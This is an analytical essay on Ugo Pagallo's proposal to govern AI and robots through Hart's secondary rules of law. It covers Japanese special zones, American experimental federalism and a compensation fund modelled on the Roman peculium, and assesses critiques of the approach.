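# Ugo Pagallo's proposal to govern AI through the secondary rules of law

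## What are secondary rules of law, and why did Pagallo turn to them?

Ugo Pagallo is a legal philosopher at the University of Turin. In a 2017 book chapter and several companion papers from 2016 to 2018, he advised lawmakers who do not yet know how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Before they settle what the makers and users of robots must do, he argued, they should experiment, using the rules that govern how law itself changes. They might relax the law in special zones where people can test robots in public, or let different jurisdictions try different rules. These experiments would be provisional, and lawmakers would use the results to choose more lasting rules.

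### Hart's two kinds of rule

Pagallo took the terms "primary rules" and "secondary rules" from H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished them in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart was arguing against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who had explained law as a sovereign's orders backed by threats. Austin's account roughly fits a criminal statute, but it doesn't fit the rules that enable a parliament to legislate or two people to make a contract, because those rules don't order anyone to do anything.

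In Hart's scheme, a primary rule requires people to do something or refrain from it, whether they wish to or not. For example, drivers must stop at a red light. A secondary rule is a rule about primary rules. It lets people, by doing or saying certain things, introduce new primary rules, cancel or modify old ones, or control how they operate. Hart wrote that primary rules impose duties and secondary rules confer powers. A driver who ignores a red light therefore breaks the law, while a person who never uses the power to make a will breaks no rule. Someone who writes a will without the necessary witnesses commits no offence either, but the will has no effect.

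Hart used a story to explain why a society would want secondary rules. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, calls it a fable, because Hart did not care whether any real legal system began this way. In the story, a community has only primary rules, all of them customs. As it grows larger and more complicated, its members become less certain what the rules are. The rules also stay the same while conditions change, because nobody has the authority to alter them. And people waste energy quarrelling over whether someone has broken a rule, because nobody has the authority to decide.

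Each defect has its own remedy:

- A rule of recognition answers the uncertainty by giving people a way to identify the valid rules. A resident who doubts that a parking ban is genuine can check whether the council adopted it.
- A rule of change answers the standstill. Parliament can vote to lower a speed limit.
- A rule of adjudication answers the inefficiency. A court can decide, with authority, whether a particular driver was speeding.

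Gardner corrects Hart's slogan about duties and powers, drawing on a later passage in the same chapter. Every rule that confers a power is secondary, but some secondary rules impose duties, such as a judge's duty to apply parliament's statutes. A rule is secondary because it regulates other rules. Rules of change remain the clearest case of power-conferring rules. They specify how a legislature can make law, but not what law it should make.

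Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, lists all three kinds of secondary rule but uses only the rules of change, which allow lawmakers to create, modify or suppress primary rules. He sets aside recognition and adjudication, along with Hart's wider theory of law. Whether a special zone is a rule of change in Hart's sense is open to dispute. Pagallo's problem also differs slightly from Hart's, because the people in the fable had no means of changing their rules, whereas Pagallo worries that modern legislatures have the means but do not know what to change the rules to.

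### A technique for governing techniques

Pagallo came to this worry through robot ethics, where philosophers were debating whether a robot's designers should follow utilitarianism, Kantian duty or virtue ethics. In *Even Angels Need the Rules* (2016), Pagallo imagined that they all agreed. The title reverses Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they had understanding. Pagallo replied that even a nation of angels would need rules, including legal ones, to coordinate and cooperate. Even if everyone agreed on how a robot ought to behave, a court would still have to decide who should pay when it behaves otherwise, and a legislature would still have to determine whether existing law already covers the case.

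Pagallo describes law as a "meta-technology", a technique for governing other techniques. For robots, he gives it two aims. The first is to balance the interests of owners, who do not want their robots' decisions to ruin them, with those of people who need to deal with the robots safely. The second is to leave room for technology to advance, so the law should neither hinder responsible innovation nor need constant revision to keep up.

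Lawmakers can miss the second aim by writing law that events overtake or law that hinders innovation. In *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, Pagallo (2017) gives the European Union's 2000 directive on electronic money as an example of law that events overtook. New forms of online payment such as PayPal soon appeared, and legislators had to replace the directive with a new one in 2009. His example of law that hinders innovation is the regulation of robots, where he thinks lawmakers have got themselves stuck.

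### The deadlock

Some robots learn from their surroundings, so two machines of the same model can come to act quite differently, depending on where they work and how people train and treat them. This unpredictability makes it harder to apply the law of negligence, which depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and taken care to prevent it.

Strict liability and the precautionary principle are familiar ways for lawmakers to deal with an activity whose dangers they cannot foresee. Strict liability makes somebody, typically the producer or the user, pay for harm whether or not that person was at fault. Its economic rationale is that people will do less of a dangerous thing if they must pay for all the damage. Under the precautionary principle, lawmakers restrict an activity in advance because it might prove harmful. Both make people more cautious about building or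 using robots. Pagallo's concern is that they also discourage people from testing robots, and that the more effective strict liability is, the less testing there will be.

Less testing means less data, so nobody knows how probable the accidents are, what consequences they have or what they cost. Without those figures, insurers cannot work out a premium, and lawmakers cannot design a better liability scheme, since any such scheme must put a price on the risk. The old rules therefore stay in place and keep discouraging the tests that might have shown how to replace them, which Pagallo calls a vicious circle.

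Pagallo found the same gap with self-driving cars. In *Three Lessons Learned for Intelligent Transport Systems that Abide by the Law* (2016), he observed that although such cars had already driven millions of miles, the data were still too thin to set insurance premiums. One way to get the data is to release the machines and record the casualties. According to a study sponsored by the US Navy, the first deaths might be needed to establish the level of risk. Pagallo calls this approach intolerable in the military and worse in civilian life.

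Strict liability makes a particular person pay for any accident, but it does not forbid testing, and a rich company, or one that expects few accidents, may decide to go ahead. Those millions of miles show that some companies were testing on a large scale while questions of liability were still unsettled. The argument therefore holds only if liability deters enough testing, of the right sort, to keep lawmakers ignorant. That is plausible for a small firm with an unfamiliar machine, but it needs evidence. The evidence Pagallo offers in 2016, 2017 and 2018 is a set of Italian rules about drones.

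### The Italian drone rules

Italy's civil aviation authority, ENAC, issued the second version of its regulation *Remotely Piloted Aerial Vehicles* in July 2015 and revised it that December. Its 37 articles are, as Pagallo says, "extremely detailed". Ordinarily, the pilot of a drone under 25 kilograms had to be an adult with a medical certificate and a pilot's certificate from an approved training centre, and had to wear a high-visibility vest with the words "pilota di RPA". Ordinary flights had to take place in daylight and within the pilot's sight, no more than 150 metres up and 500 metres away. Without a further risk assessment, the drone had to keep at least 150 metres from congested areas and 50 metres from anyone outside the operator's control. Flights over crowds were illegal. Most important for Pagallo's argument, research and development flights needed ENAC's authorisation.

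Pagallo adapts an old joke about computer security to suggest that the only legal drone in Italy would be one that is switched off, set in concrete and locked in a lead-lined room under armed guard.

The regulation is less forbidding than the joke implies. Operators preparing for commercial work had to carry out experimental flights first, and certified pilots could make these over unpopulated areas without notifying ENAC. Operators had to send ENAC data on their flights every year and report any accident or serious incident within 72 hours. ENAC could also authorise longer and higher flights based on a risk assessment, and it applied lighter rules to very small drones that it had found harmless. *Remotely Piloted Aerial Vehicles* therefore required operators to collect some of the information that Pagallo says lawmakers lack under such rules.

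The Italian drone market also remained active. In November 2015, a few weeks before the December revision, the Italian news agency ANSA (2015) reported that more than 1,200 drones were flying under ENAC's rules and that around 600 companies were making or using them. Luciano Castro of the Roma Drone Conference said the number of companies was still growing, but he blamed some of the industry's problems on "legal restrictions", slow public commissions and the many operators who flew illegally.

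The passages on testing, flight limits and permits set conditions that a pilot or operator must meet before taking off, so they illustrate the precautionary half of Pagallo's argument. They are not rules of strict liability, and so are weak evidence on whether fear of paying damages stops people from testing. They better support his other complaint, about constant revision, since ENAC approved the first version in December 2013 and there were three versions in about two years. But a regulator that revises its rules often may be learning from experience.

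Part of the example still holds. ENAC's rules made it easiest to test drones over empty fields, but such flights don't show how a drone behaves among people. Lawmakers who want to know how robots and the public interact need tests where the public is present, and the Italian rules were strictest for those tests.

### Loopholes

A deadlock arises where rules exist but lawmakers lack the knowledge to improve them. Pagallo distinguishes this from a loophole, where no rule covers the case. He looks for loopholes mainly in criminal law because of what continental lawyers call the principle of legality, under which there can be no crime or punishment without an existing criminal law. In a civil dispute about damages, a judge can often reason by analogy, perhaps by comparing an unfamiliar robot to an animal whose keeper must answer for it. A criminal court cannot convict on an analogy, however bad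 the conduct. If robots make a new kind of wrong possible, those who commit it go unpunished until the legislature makes it a crime.

Pagallo's main example is hypothetical but starts from a real event. In May 2014 a venture capital firm called Deep Knowledge announced that it had appointed Vital, a system for predicting successful investments, to its board. Pagallo imagines that a bad prediction by such a system leads to the company's fraudulent bankruptcy. He argues that prosecutors could charge the human directors over the bankruptcy but not over the fraud, because the directors did not intend to defraud anyone. Only the corporation or the robot itself could face the more serious fraud charge, and most legal systems would have to amend their law before they could prosecute either. The gap is narrower in countries that already hold corporations criminally responsible. To close such a loophole,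 lawmakers have to write a new primary rule, much as they did for computer crimes in the early 1990s.

In *When Morals Ain't Enough*, Pagallo (2017) treats whether criminal law has a gap as a question about primary rules. He turns to secondary rules to deal with the missing data on risk.

### The quarrel over electronic persons

While Pagallo was writing, the public argument about robots and law turned to whether robots should have a legal status of their own. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution inviting the European Commission to consider a range of legal solutions, including a special status, in the long run, that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. That October, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. A group of AI and robotics experts attacked the Parliament's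 idea in an open letter in April 2018. The Commission published its own document on AI the same month, left electronic persons out of it, and promised guidance on the existing directive on defective products.

Critics feared that people would use their robots to escape liability, and that a robot without money could not compensate anyone. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co.*, Pagallo (2018) thought that both sides were confusing legal persons with agents that can make binding deals. A legal person has rights and duties of its own. An agent can make binding deals without being a legal person, provided some arrangement covers its debts. Enslaved people in ancient Rome were not legal persons, but they did business backed by the *peculium*, a sum that the head of the household granted them. A fleet of self-driving cars might have a digital *peculium*.

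Pagallo advised lawmakers to set aside full personhood for now, and to take these narrower forms of accountability seriously and test them. He thought neither camp could settle on principle whether they would work, because that was an empirical question. He had already concluded in 2016 that the more people disagree about the content of the primary rules, the more useful the rules of change become. The *peculium* also raises the same deadlock again, because deciding how much money to put in it requires knowing how often the cars will crash and how much the crashes will cost.

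## What does Pagallo propose, and how is it meant to work?

In his 2017 book chapter, Pagallo examines three legal issues in AI and robotics: the techniques law uses to try to govern innovation, who is responsible for harm caused by civilian machines, and the risk that legislation will hold back useful research. The third issue leads him to propose that lawmakers develop specific secondary rules, which he argues would help them understand which primary rules they need. He calls special zones for AI and robotics "a smart way to overcome current deadlocks of the law".

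Pagallo's proposal has two halves. Governments open the zones, then use the results to write lasting rules. Someone who read only about the first half might mistake him for an advocate of deregulation, since he praises the zones for being "highly deregulated".

Zones are the only device in the chapter's abstract. Pagallo's companion papers of 2016 and 2018 add experimental federalism, or competition between jurisdictions.

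### Special zones

The Japanese government approved the world's first special zone for robots, or *Tokku*, in November 2003. It covered Fukuoka prefecture and the city of Kitakyushu, and a laboratory at Waseda University used it from 2004 to 2007 to test two-legged robots on public roads. Pagallo lists five zones and the law at issue in each: road traffic law in Fukuoka (2003), radio law in Kansai (2005), privacy in Kyoto (2008), safety governance and tax in Tsukuba (2011), and traffic law on highways in Sagami (2013). So many branches of law come up because a robot in a street takes up space on the road, may transmit by radio, and may film passers-by.

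Researchers who had studied the Waseda robots believed that, without deregulation, Japan's legal system would obstruct both the robot business and the safety of people living alongside robots, and Pagallo adopted their view. Some of these researchers came from the laboratory that ran the tests, so they knew the obstacles first-hand but also had an interest in removing them.

In his paper on self-driving cars, Pagallo says engineers should use a zone to learn how people might lose control of the machines, how to design systems that avoid undesirable behaviour, and how the machines react in different settings and meet people's needs. He says officials should use it to learn how to manage the legal requirements that often block such research, including safety permits, consent to the use of personal data, and insurance.

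The relaxation could be modest. Japan's National Police Agency described its measure for robot walking tests as a change to prefectural rules, to make clear that the police could issue road-use permits for tests on pavements. Researchers still needed permission, but they now knew which permit to request.

### How one zone worked

Official records from Tsukuba, a science city north-east of Tokyo, document one exemption from the first request to a change in national rules. It concerned "ride-on mobility support robots", which include the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider steers standing up. Japanese law classed these machines as cars or motorised bicycles, depending on their power, so they had to meet the safety standards for those vehicles to be ridden on public roads.

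Japan's 2002 Act on Special Zones for Structural Reform lets a city ask the national government for an exemption, and Tsukuba did so in autumn 2009. According to the transport ministry's *Request for a Special Zone for Public-Road Trials of Ride-On Mobility Support Robots* (2010), the city wanted the law to treat the robots much like power-assisted bicycles on certain pavements. But the ministry and the police agency planned to allow only trials on particular roads, with safety measures suited to the robots and the traffic. In Hart's terms, the Act is the best candidate for a rule of change, because it gives officials a power to alter other rules. The exemption is a primary rule that applies in a small area.

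The government certified the zone in March 2011, and the trials began that June. *Project for the Social Implementation of Ride-On Mobility Support Robots* (City of Tsukuba, 2015) lists the conditions. Each trial needed a road-use permit and official approval to depart from the vehicle standards. Riders had to travel with safety staff and keep to designated routes, such as shared cycle and pedestrian paths at least three metres wide. People rode Segways on crime-prevention patrols, on sightseeing tours and to work, and developers rode other robots that steered themselves. The city logged accidents and near misses and surveyed passing pedestrians.

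By September 2014 the city had recorded 498 days of trials, 1,654 participants and 12,793 kilometres, with no accidents or notable near misses. About three-quarters of the pedestrians who answered the survey approved of robots on the pavement. The city concluded that robots and pedestrians could share a pavement as long as riders were trained and slowed down near people.

The trial's 12,793 kilometres without an accident were too few for an insurer to work out how rare accidents were. If accidents happened at random, at an average rate of one every 4,300 kilometres, riders would still have about a 5% chance of covering the whole distance without one. The trial therefore showed only that very frequent accidents were unlikely under close supervision and on chosen routes.

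The Tsukuba trials were still enough to change a national rule. Under the Japanese scheme, officials evaluate the exemptions and consider whether to extend them to the whole country, as the government's special-zones headquarters (2015) explains in *On the Timing of Evaluations of Special Regulatory Measures*. In March 2015 the evaluation committee received a draft opinion in favour of extending Tsukuba's exemption, because three years of trials had revealed no harm. The transport ministry (2015), in *Special Measures for Ride-On Mobility Support Robots*, cites that opinion as the reason for amending its vehicle regulations, a change planned to take effect on 10 July. Pagallo has this sequence in mind, and the Japanese case is the clearest evidence that it can happen.

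In April 2015, at the request of private companies, Japan's government created a similar exemption for individual firms. The economy ministry (2015) explained in *A New Regulatory Exemption for Ride-On Mobility Support Robots on Public Roads* that this would permit trials in more built-up places with narrow roads, which the zones had not covered.

In July the transport ministry extended the permission to hold trials, on the same conditions as before. Four months later the city of Tsukuba (2015) complained in *Tsukuba Mobility Robot Zone Proposal* that the robots had hardly entered ordinary use because so many conditions remained. The city had received 122 visits from businesses and others interested in running tours, but many had to give up because they had no suitable roads. Tsukuba had wanted the law to treat riders as pedestrians, like people in electric wheelchairs. Six years after Tsukuba's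 first request, Japan had a national rule for trials but still lacked the rule for everyday use that the city was asking for.

The trials are also only indirect evidence about the unpredictable robots that led Pagallo to recommend the zones, since a person steers a Segway. Even the self-steering robots in Tsukuba carried a rider. In November 2015 the city was still asking for permission to run them without one, because traffic law assumed that a driver controlled the steering and brakes.

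Japan later amended its Road Traffic Act to cover the ordinary use of different machines, small remote-operated vehicles such as delivery robots. The amendment took effect in April 2023. Kagoshima's prefectural police (2023) explain in *Road-Use Permits for Public-Road Trials of Pavement Robots* that companies had previously needed a road-use permit to test such robots, but that an operator could now run one after notifying the prefecture's public safety commission. The amendment also created a permit system for driverless vehicles, as Oita's prefectural police (2023) describe in *Traffic Policing under the Amended Road Traffic Act*.

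The zones may have contributed to this change, since they had brought robot trials within the permit system years earlier. But the Kagoshima police refer to trials under ordinary road-use permits, so the 2023 rule is weaker evidence for the zones than the 2015 rule. Robots outside the new category still need permits for trials because, according to the National Police Agency's *Handling of Public-Road Trials of Pavement Robots* (2026), their technical safety is not yet established. However, the local police chief must grant a permit if the trial meets the legal conditions.

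Pagallo cites similar experiments in Europe. Sweden sponsored a large pilot project with self-driving cars in everyday traffic, and Germany allowed Audi to test one on the A9 motorway between Ingolstadt and Nuremberg. He wants governments to extend the method to other kinds of robot, and notes that Western carmakers fell behind in the early 1980s when Japanese firms filled their factories with robots. That is a reason to pay attention to Japan, but it is not evidence that robot zones work, because those factories succeeded two decades before the first zone.

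### Experimental federalism

Under the second device, each jurisdiction adopts its own rules for its whole territory, not just a special district, and lawmakers elsewhere see how they turn out. Pagallo takes the idea from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the 1932 US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and officials could refuse one if existing companies already met the demand. The Court struck the law down. Brandeis would have upheld it, arguing that a single state can serve as a laboratory and try a social or economic experiment without risk to the rest of the country.

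Brandeis described states as laboratories to defend their freedom to restrict a trade, while Pagallo applies the idea mostly to states that opened their roads to self-driving cars. The idea covers both cases, because a strict law is as much an experiment as a lenient one. Pagallo also speaks of a "beneficial competition" among legal systems, which is different from experimentation. A state might copy its neighbour's law because the law reduced accidents or because it attracted a car company, and the state learns which rule is safer only in the first case.

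His main example is American law on self-driving cars. In June 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorise them on public roads. Pagallo counts seven states with such laws by 2016, and 21 plus the District of Columbia by February 2018. These figures show that states were willing to legislate while the technology was still developing, but not whether the later states had studied the results in the earlier ones.

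Pagallo pairs the state laws with the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the US Department of Transportation adopted in September 2016. He admires what he calls its implementation neutrality, meaning that it deals specifically with automated vehicles but does not favour one way of building them. A neutral rule might, for example, require a car to detect pedestrians at night and let the maker choose between cameras and laser sensors. Lawmakers can then experiment with rules without deciding which design should prevail.

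In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the Self Drive Act, a bill for national rules on the safety assessment, cybersecurity and data privacy of automated vehicles. Pagallo thought the process should continue this way, with the states trying out rules first and the federal legislature then choosing primary rules for the country. In 2018 he called it an open question whether the Senate would pass similar provisions. It did not, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

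One bill's failure doesn't refute the method, but it points to a difference between Pagallo's two devices. Under the Japanese scheme, officials evaluate an exemption and have to consider whether to extend it. Congress has no such duty towards the states' experiments and can ignore them for as long as its members disagree.

Pagallo's European example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data. It requires companies to assess in advance how a risky new technology will affect people's rights, and in some cases to consult a national supervisory authority. He thinks that leaving these powers with national authorities may encourage useful competition between them, even though they all apply the same law.

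Pagallo concedes three limits. The first is that a company selling in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to design a product for each, as internet companies did with data protection. This could spoil the experiment, because if every manufacturer builds for the strictest state, nobody learns how the more lenient rules would have worked. The second limit is fragmentation. Technical standards and coordination between authorities can reduce it, but Pagallo accepts that rules of change alone do not guarantee that national systems will fit together. The third is that competition between legal systems is provisional, a way to find out which primary rules to adopt at the federal level.

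Pagallo warned in 2016 that neither the American approach nor the Japanese zones would guarantee a single right answer. Lawmakers might agree to soften strict liability for self-driving cars and still disagree about whether to put data protection or transparency first. An experiment can inform that choice, but they would still have to compromise.

### Testing a digital *peculium*

The digital *peculium*, a fund that would compensate victims of crashes involving a fleet of self-driving cars, is a practical example of the method. Many countries require drivers to carry insurance and also keep a public fund for victims of road accidents; Pagallo cites an Italian decree of 2005. He suggests that a fund built into a car-sharing system could serve the same purpose for self-driving cars. It would be most useful where responsibility is hard to divide, for example among the carmaker, a software supplier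 and the company that runs the fleet. The victim could collect from the fund without waiting for them to settle who was at fault.

Pagallo describes a second function of the *peculium* in the notes to the 2017 chapter. It would limit the owner's liability to the value of the fund, perhaps with compulsory insurance as well. Owners would know the most they could lose, and others would know that there was money to meet a claim.

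Officials have to decide how large the fund should be. For example, a city might have 200 shared cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year, or 10 million kilometres in total. If officials guess that the cars will injure someone once per million kilometres, and that each crash will cost €40,000, they should expect ten crashes a year, costing €400,000. Some years will be worse than average, so to be 99% sure of paying every claim in a given year, the fund would need enough for 18 crashes, or €720,000. If the true crash rate is twice what officials guessed, it would need enough for 31 crashes, or €1.24 million, to be equally sure. Victims go unpaid if the fund is too small, but an oversized fund ties up money and may keep small companies out of the market.

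A zone could narrow the range, but slowly. If the fleet had ten crashes in its first year, its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 18 a year. The trial would have to run for several years or include more cars. It would also have to be far bigger than Tsukuba's, where riders covered 12,793 kilometres. At one crash per million kilometres, the chance of a crash over that distance would have been only about 1%.

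The legal exemption would also be of a new kind. Tsukuba's exemption covered vehicle standards and road use, and none of the five zones on Pagallo's list dealt mainly with compensation for accidents. To test a *peculium*, the legislature would have to let the fleet's owner limit its liability inside the zone. An insurer or the state would need to pay any claims that the fund could not meet, since otherwise injured pedestrians who never agreed to the experiment would bear some of their own losses.

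Officials could compare the zone with a similar city where a fleet operates under ordinary liability law. They would record how often the cars crashed in each, how much victims received and how long they waited. The comparison would also test critics' fear that people will use robots to escape liability, because an owner whose losses are capped may spend less on maintenance. If victims in the zone were paid sooner and the crash rate was no higher, the legislature could set a minimum fund per car for the whole country. If ordinary insurers paid just as quickly, the legislature would have good reason to drop the *peculium* and keep compulsory insurance.

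## Does the argument hold?

Pagallo's case depends on three claims: that his devices are secondary rules, that experiments can show lawmakers which primary rules to adopt, and that governments may fairly run such experiments among the public. The critics named below were writing about legal experiments in general, not in response to Pagallo. The unattributed objections come from comparing his texts with Hart's and with the record of the Japanese trials.

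### Are the devices secondary rules?

Pagallo (2017), in *AI features, legal futures*, sorts the secondary rules that might help with AI into experiments, techniques and procedures. The experiments are the special zones. The techniques are experimental federalism and implementation neutrality. The procedures are rules of "procedural regularity", for determining whether somebody reached a decision fairly and correctly. For example, a bank that uses software to refuse loans might have to prove that it applied the same test to every applicant.

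Pagallo (2017), in *The Legal Challenges of Big Data*, looks for secondary rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). He finds four types:

- Delegation of power. Member states can set their own safeguards for the use of personal data in statistics.
- Coordination. National supervisory authorities have to cooperate, so that their separate jurisdictions do not pull the law apart.
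- Pre-emptive procedures. These are the compulsory assessments and consultations before a risky use of data.
- Judicial remedies. People can authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, which helps when a company's analysis harms them as members of a group.

Delegation is a clear rule of change, because it empowers a legislature to make new rules. Coordination regulates how officials apply other rules, so it counts as secondary even where it imposes duties on them. The remedies belong with Hart's rules of adjudication. But the pre-emptive procedures are mostly primary rules. A company that skips a compulsory assessment has broken the law and may have to pay a fine, like a driver who ignores a red light. Pagallo partly concedes this when he writes that the article on consulting the authority works as instructions for conduct. He then points to another article, which determines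 which country's authority is competent. That second article is a secondary rule, but it doesn't make the duty to consult secondary.

Implementation neutrality may be neither a primary nor a secondary rule. A legislator who requires cars to detect pedestrians at night, without naming a sensor, has written a primary rule and followed a drafting policy. The policy becomes a secondary rule only if the law requires the legislator to follow it. In 2013 the European Parliament passed an amendment to the draft GDPR saying that the Commission "shall promote technological neutrality" when it implemented certain acts, which would have imposed a duty about how to make rules. In the final text, neutrality appears in a recital, a part of the preamble that helps explain a law but is not binding by itself.

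Pagallo's own use of "implementation neutrality" also shifts. He contrasts it with "technological indifference", where a rule applies in the same way whatever the technology. In his 2016 paper on self-driving cars, he gave the GDPR as an example of indifference. A few months later, he discussed the regulation under the heading of implementation neutrality.

The zones combine both kinds of rule. In *Experimental legislation concerning technological & governance innovation* (2015), published before "LegalAIze", the Dutch law professor Michiel Heldeweg applied Hart's distinction to legal experiments. He separates rules of power, which let somebody make or alter law, from rules of conduct, which determine what people must or may do. His main example is the Dutch Electricity Act. Dutch law normally keeps the production, distribution and consumption of electricity apart, but one article allows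 exceptions so that neighbourhood cooperatives can try running their own smart grids. The power to grant an exception is a secondary rule, and the cooperative's permission to combine the activities is a primary rule.

The same division applies to a *Tokku*. Pagallo calls the zones secondary rules, which is true of the statute that lets officials create them but not of most of the rules Tsukuba's riders had to obey, since even a relaxed traffic rule is a primary rule.

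Pagallo later moved closer to Heldeweg's picture. In *The middle-out approach* (2019), Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin study forms of governance between top-down legislation and bottom-up self-regulation. One example is the GDPR's principle of accountability. The law sets the principles and companies choose how to meet them, but they must be able to prove that they have. The three describe such arrangements as combinations of primary and secondary rules. They doubt that the GDPR's version would suit AI as a whole, because there is no agreed list of principles for every field of AI, AI raises legal problems beyond personal data, and cars, drones and medical systems already have their own rules.

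Describing governance as a mixture removes much of the difficulty, because nobody then has to show that every part of a scheme is secondary. Yet Pagallo and colleagues still class special zones, including one for drones that opened in Antwerp in January 2019, as secondary rules. They also say they are not trying to determine whether any of their models would work, so the paper offers a vocabulary for the proposal but no new evidence for it.

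In a footnote to his article on big data, Pagallo says he can use Hart's distinction without accepting the wider theory behind it, and he borrows from the legal philosophers Hans Kelsen and Ronald Dworkin on the same terms. This is a fair answer to the objection that he ignores Hart's account of what a legal system is. It doesn't help with the compulsory assessments or the traffic rules, because those don't fit the distinction itself.

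A more serious problem is that lawmakers have no reason to prefer a zone to a ban just because a zone relies on secondary rules. A parliament also uses a rule of change when it prohibits delivery robots or makes their owners strictly liable. The zone's advantages are that it is temporary, limited and open to evaluation, and Pagallo could have argued for it on those grounds without mentioning Hart. Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules is still useful for designing a zone, because it draws attention to who may suspend a rule, for how long, and who has to act on the results.

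### Can experiments show which primary rules to adopt?

A government can lift a rule so that a company can test its product, or it can try out a new rule to see whether it works better than the old one. Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong (2021), in *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products*, call the first an experiment "by" legislation and the second an experiment "with" legislation. When a government experiments with legislation, it often applies the new rule to one group and keeps another under the old rule for comparison. Pagallo's zones are mainly experiments by legislation, yet he wants to use them to answer a question about rules.

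As Philipsen and colleagues acknowledge, officials who watch a product test also learn how they might regulate the product. They can learn how dangerous it is, which Pagallo says insurers and lawmakers don't know. How much they learn depends on the size of the test.

As an invented example, suppose that a delivery robot makes *n* trips in a zone without an accident, and that every trip carries the same independent risk *p*. The chance of having no accidents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the risk. If each accident does €100,000 of damage, the upper bound on the expected loss per trip is €300 after 1,000 accident-free trips and €10 after 30,000.

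Suppose a company earns €20 on each delivery. With a bound of €300, the damage could far exceed the earnings. With a bound of €10, the company could pay for the damage it causes, and a legislature could make it strictly liable without driving it out of business. A single accident in 30,000 trips would raise the bound only to about €16, still less than the company earns. So the central idea that enough testing can break the deadlock is sound for frequent, moderate harms.

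Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If the worst accident would cost €100 million, the upper bound on the expected loss from it is still €10,000 a trip after 30,000 clean trips. The robot would need 30 million clean trips to bring that down to €10. No city is likely to host a trial of that size, so lawmakers would have to rely on engineering analysis, simulation or experience with similar machines.

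The calculation also assumes that every trip carries the same risk, which conflicts with Pagallo's own point that robots of the same model can come to behave differently. If they do, a fleet's good average record can hide a dangerous robot. Software updates cause a similar problem, because trips made before an update are evidence about software no longer in use.

Results from a zone may also not apply elsewhere. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that badly designed legal experiments have weak internal validity, so officials cannot tell whether the changed rule caused the result, and weak external validity, so the result may not hold in other places. Tsukuba's trials are open to both criticisms. Safety staff accompanied the riders, so the clean record may be due more to them than to the exemption being harmless. A city that volunteers to host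 robots also probably has better pavements and more enthusiastic officials than most.

Ranchordás gives an example of a better-designed experiment. A government could raise the speed limit by 20 km/h on certain motorways at weekends, then compare traffic flow and air quality there with those on motorways that kept the old limit. Choosing the motorways at random would make the comparison stronger. Pagallo's list of Japanese zones includes no such comparison, because no two zones on it were used to test different answers to the same legal question.

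Governments often fall short of this standard. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, reviewed the country's legal experiments of the previous two decades. According to Ranchordás, it found contradictory objectives, badly constructed samples, and measures that authorities had extended to everyone before evaluating them. Some experiments served only to support decisions officials had already made. Pagallo's method depends on lawmakers acting on unwelcome results, which the French review suggests they are not always willing to do.

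There is, however, a good defence of modest trials. Du and Heldeweg (2018), in *An experimental approach to regulating non-military unmanned aircraft systems*, argue that a regulatory experiment is meant mainly to yield useful information, and less to prove that an innovation works. By that standard, a zone can succeed without producing a reliable accident rate. Zones are better at finding problems than at showing that none remain. For example, one near miss with a guide dog might reveal a danger that no engineer had considered, and a month of applications might reveal which permit is delaying the research.

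Data from trials in the zones cannot settle disagreements about values, such as whether the life of a self-driving car's passenger should count for more than a pedestrian's. In his paper on self-driving cars, Pagallo presents the zones as one approach to the dilemma of a car that must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. A trial could show how often this happens and whether people would ride in a car that might sacrifice them. It could also help test a warning he quotes from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, that requiring cars to minimise total deaths might lead to more deaths by delaying their adoption.

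Pagallo answers such disagreement with reasonable compromise, and he names tolerance rather than justice as the fundamental virtue of social institutions. This leaves a gap in the argument, because he also says that judging whether a compromise is reasonable requires some idea of justice. A legislature cannot work out from tolerance alone how much danger pedestrians should accept for cheaper deliveries.

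Public opinion alone cannot fill the gap, because a trial may change it. Pagallo quotes US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito's remark that dramatic technological change can leave popular expectations in flux. If residents approve of robots after living with them for three years, they may have learned that the robots are safe, or may just have got used to them.

### Is it fair to the people in the zone?

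Legal scholars have worked out standards for such experiments. Du and Heldeweg distinguish three ways to experiment with regulation. Derogation suspends a general rule for a limited time, place or group. Devolution passes the power to make rules to another authority, often a local one. Open texture relies on broad terms such as "reasonable care", whose meaning officials and courts can adapt as they learn. The *Tokku* are a form of derogation. Experimental federalism is close to devolution, although American states already hold many of the relevant powers and do not need Congress to grant them.

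Du and Heldeweg hold that a government should respect certainty, equality and proportionality however it experiments. Other writers add legality, which means officials need a legal basis for what they do.

Hart's distinction is most useful for judging legality. If a statute gives officials the power to create a zone, an elected parliament has approved the experiment in principle, including the risks that some people will bear. But if a regulator merely promises not to enforce a rule, the rule has not changed and parliament may never have considered the matter. Philipsen and colleagues found no explicit parliamentary authorisation for any of the regulatory sandboxes they examined. Japan's zones do well on this test because they are based on an Act that provides for exemptions.

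Legal certainty requires that people can work out their legal position. Ranchordás reports that lawyers now generally accept legal experiments if it is clear who is using the power to experiment, how long the experiment will last, and how officials will end and evaluate it. Companies can read the terms before applying to take part, but a pedestrian who crosses into an experimental zone on the way to work may not know that different rules apply there, or whom to sue after an accident.

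Any experiment treats some people differently from others, so equality cannot mean identical treatment. In 1993 the French Constitutional Council accepted such differences as long as the law defined the experiment's nature and scope and provided for an evaluation, after which the authorities would keep, change, extend or abandon the measure. When firms compete, Philipsen and colleagues recommend publishing the admission criteria and making room for as many applicants as possible. Pagallo's zones could meet these conditions, but he says little about how a government should choose which companies may use them.

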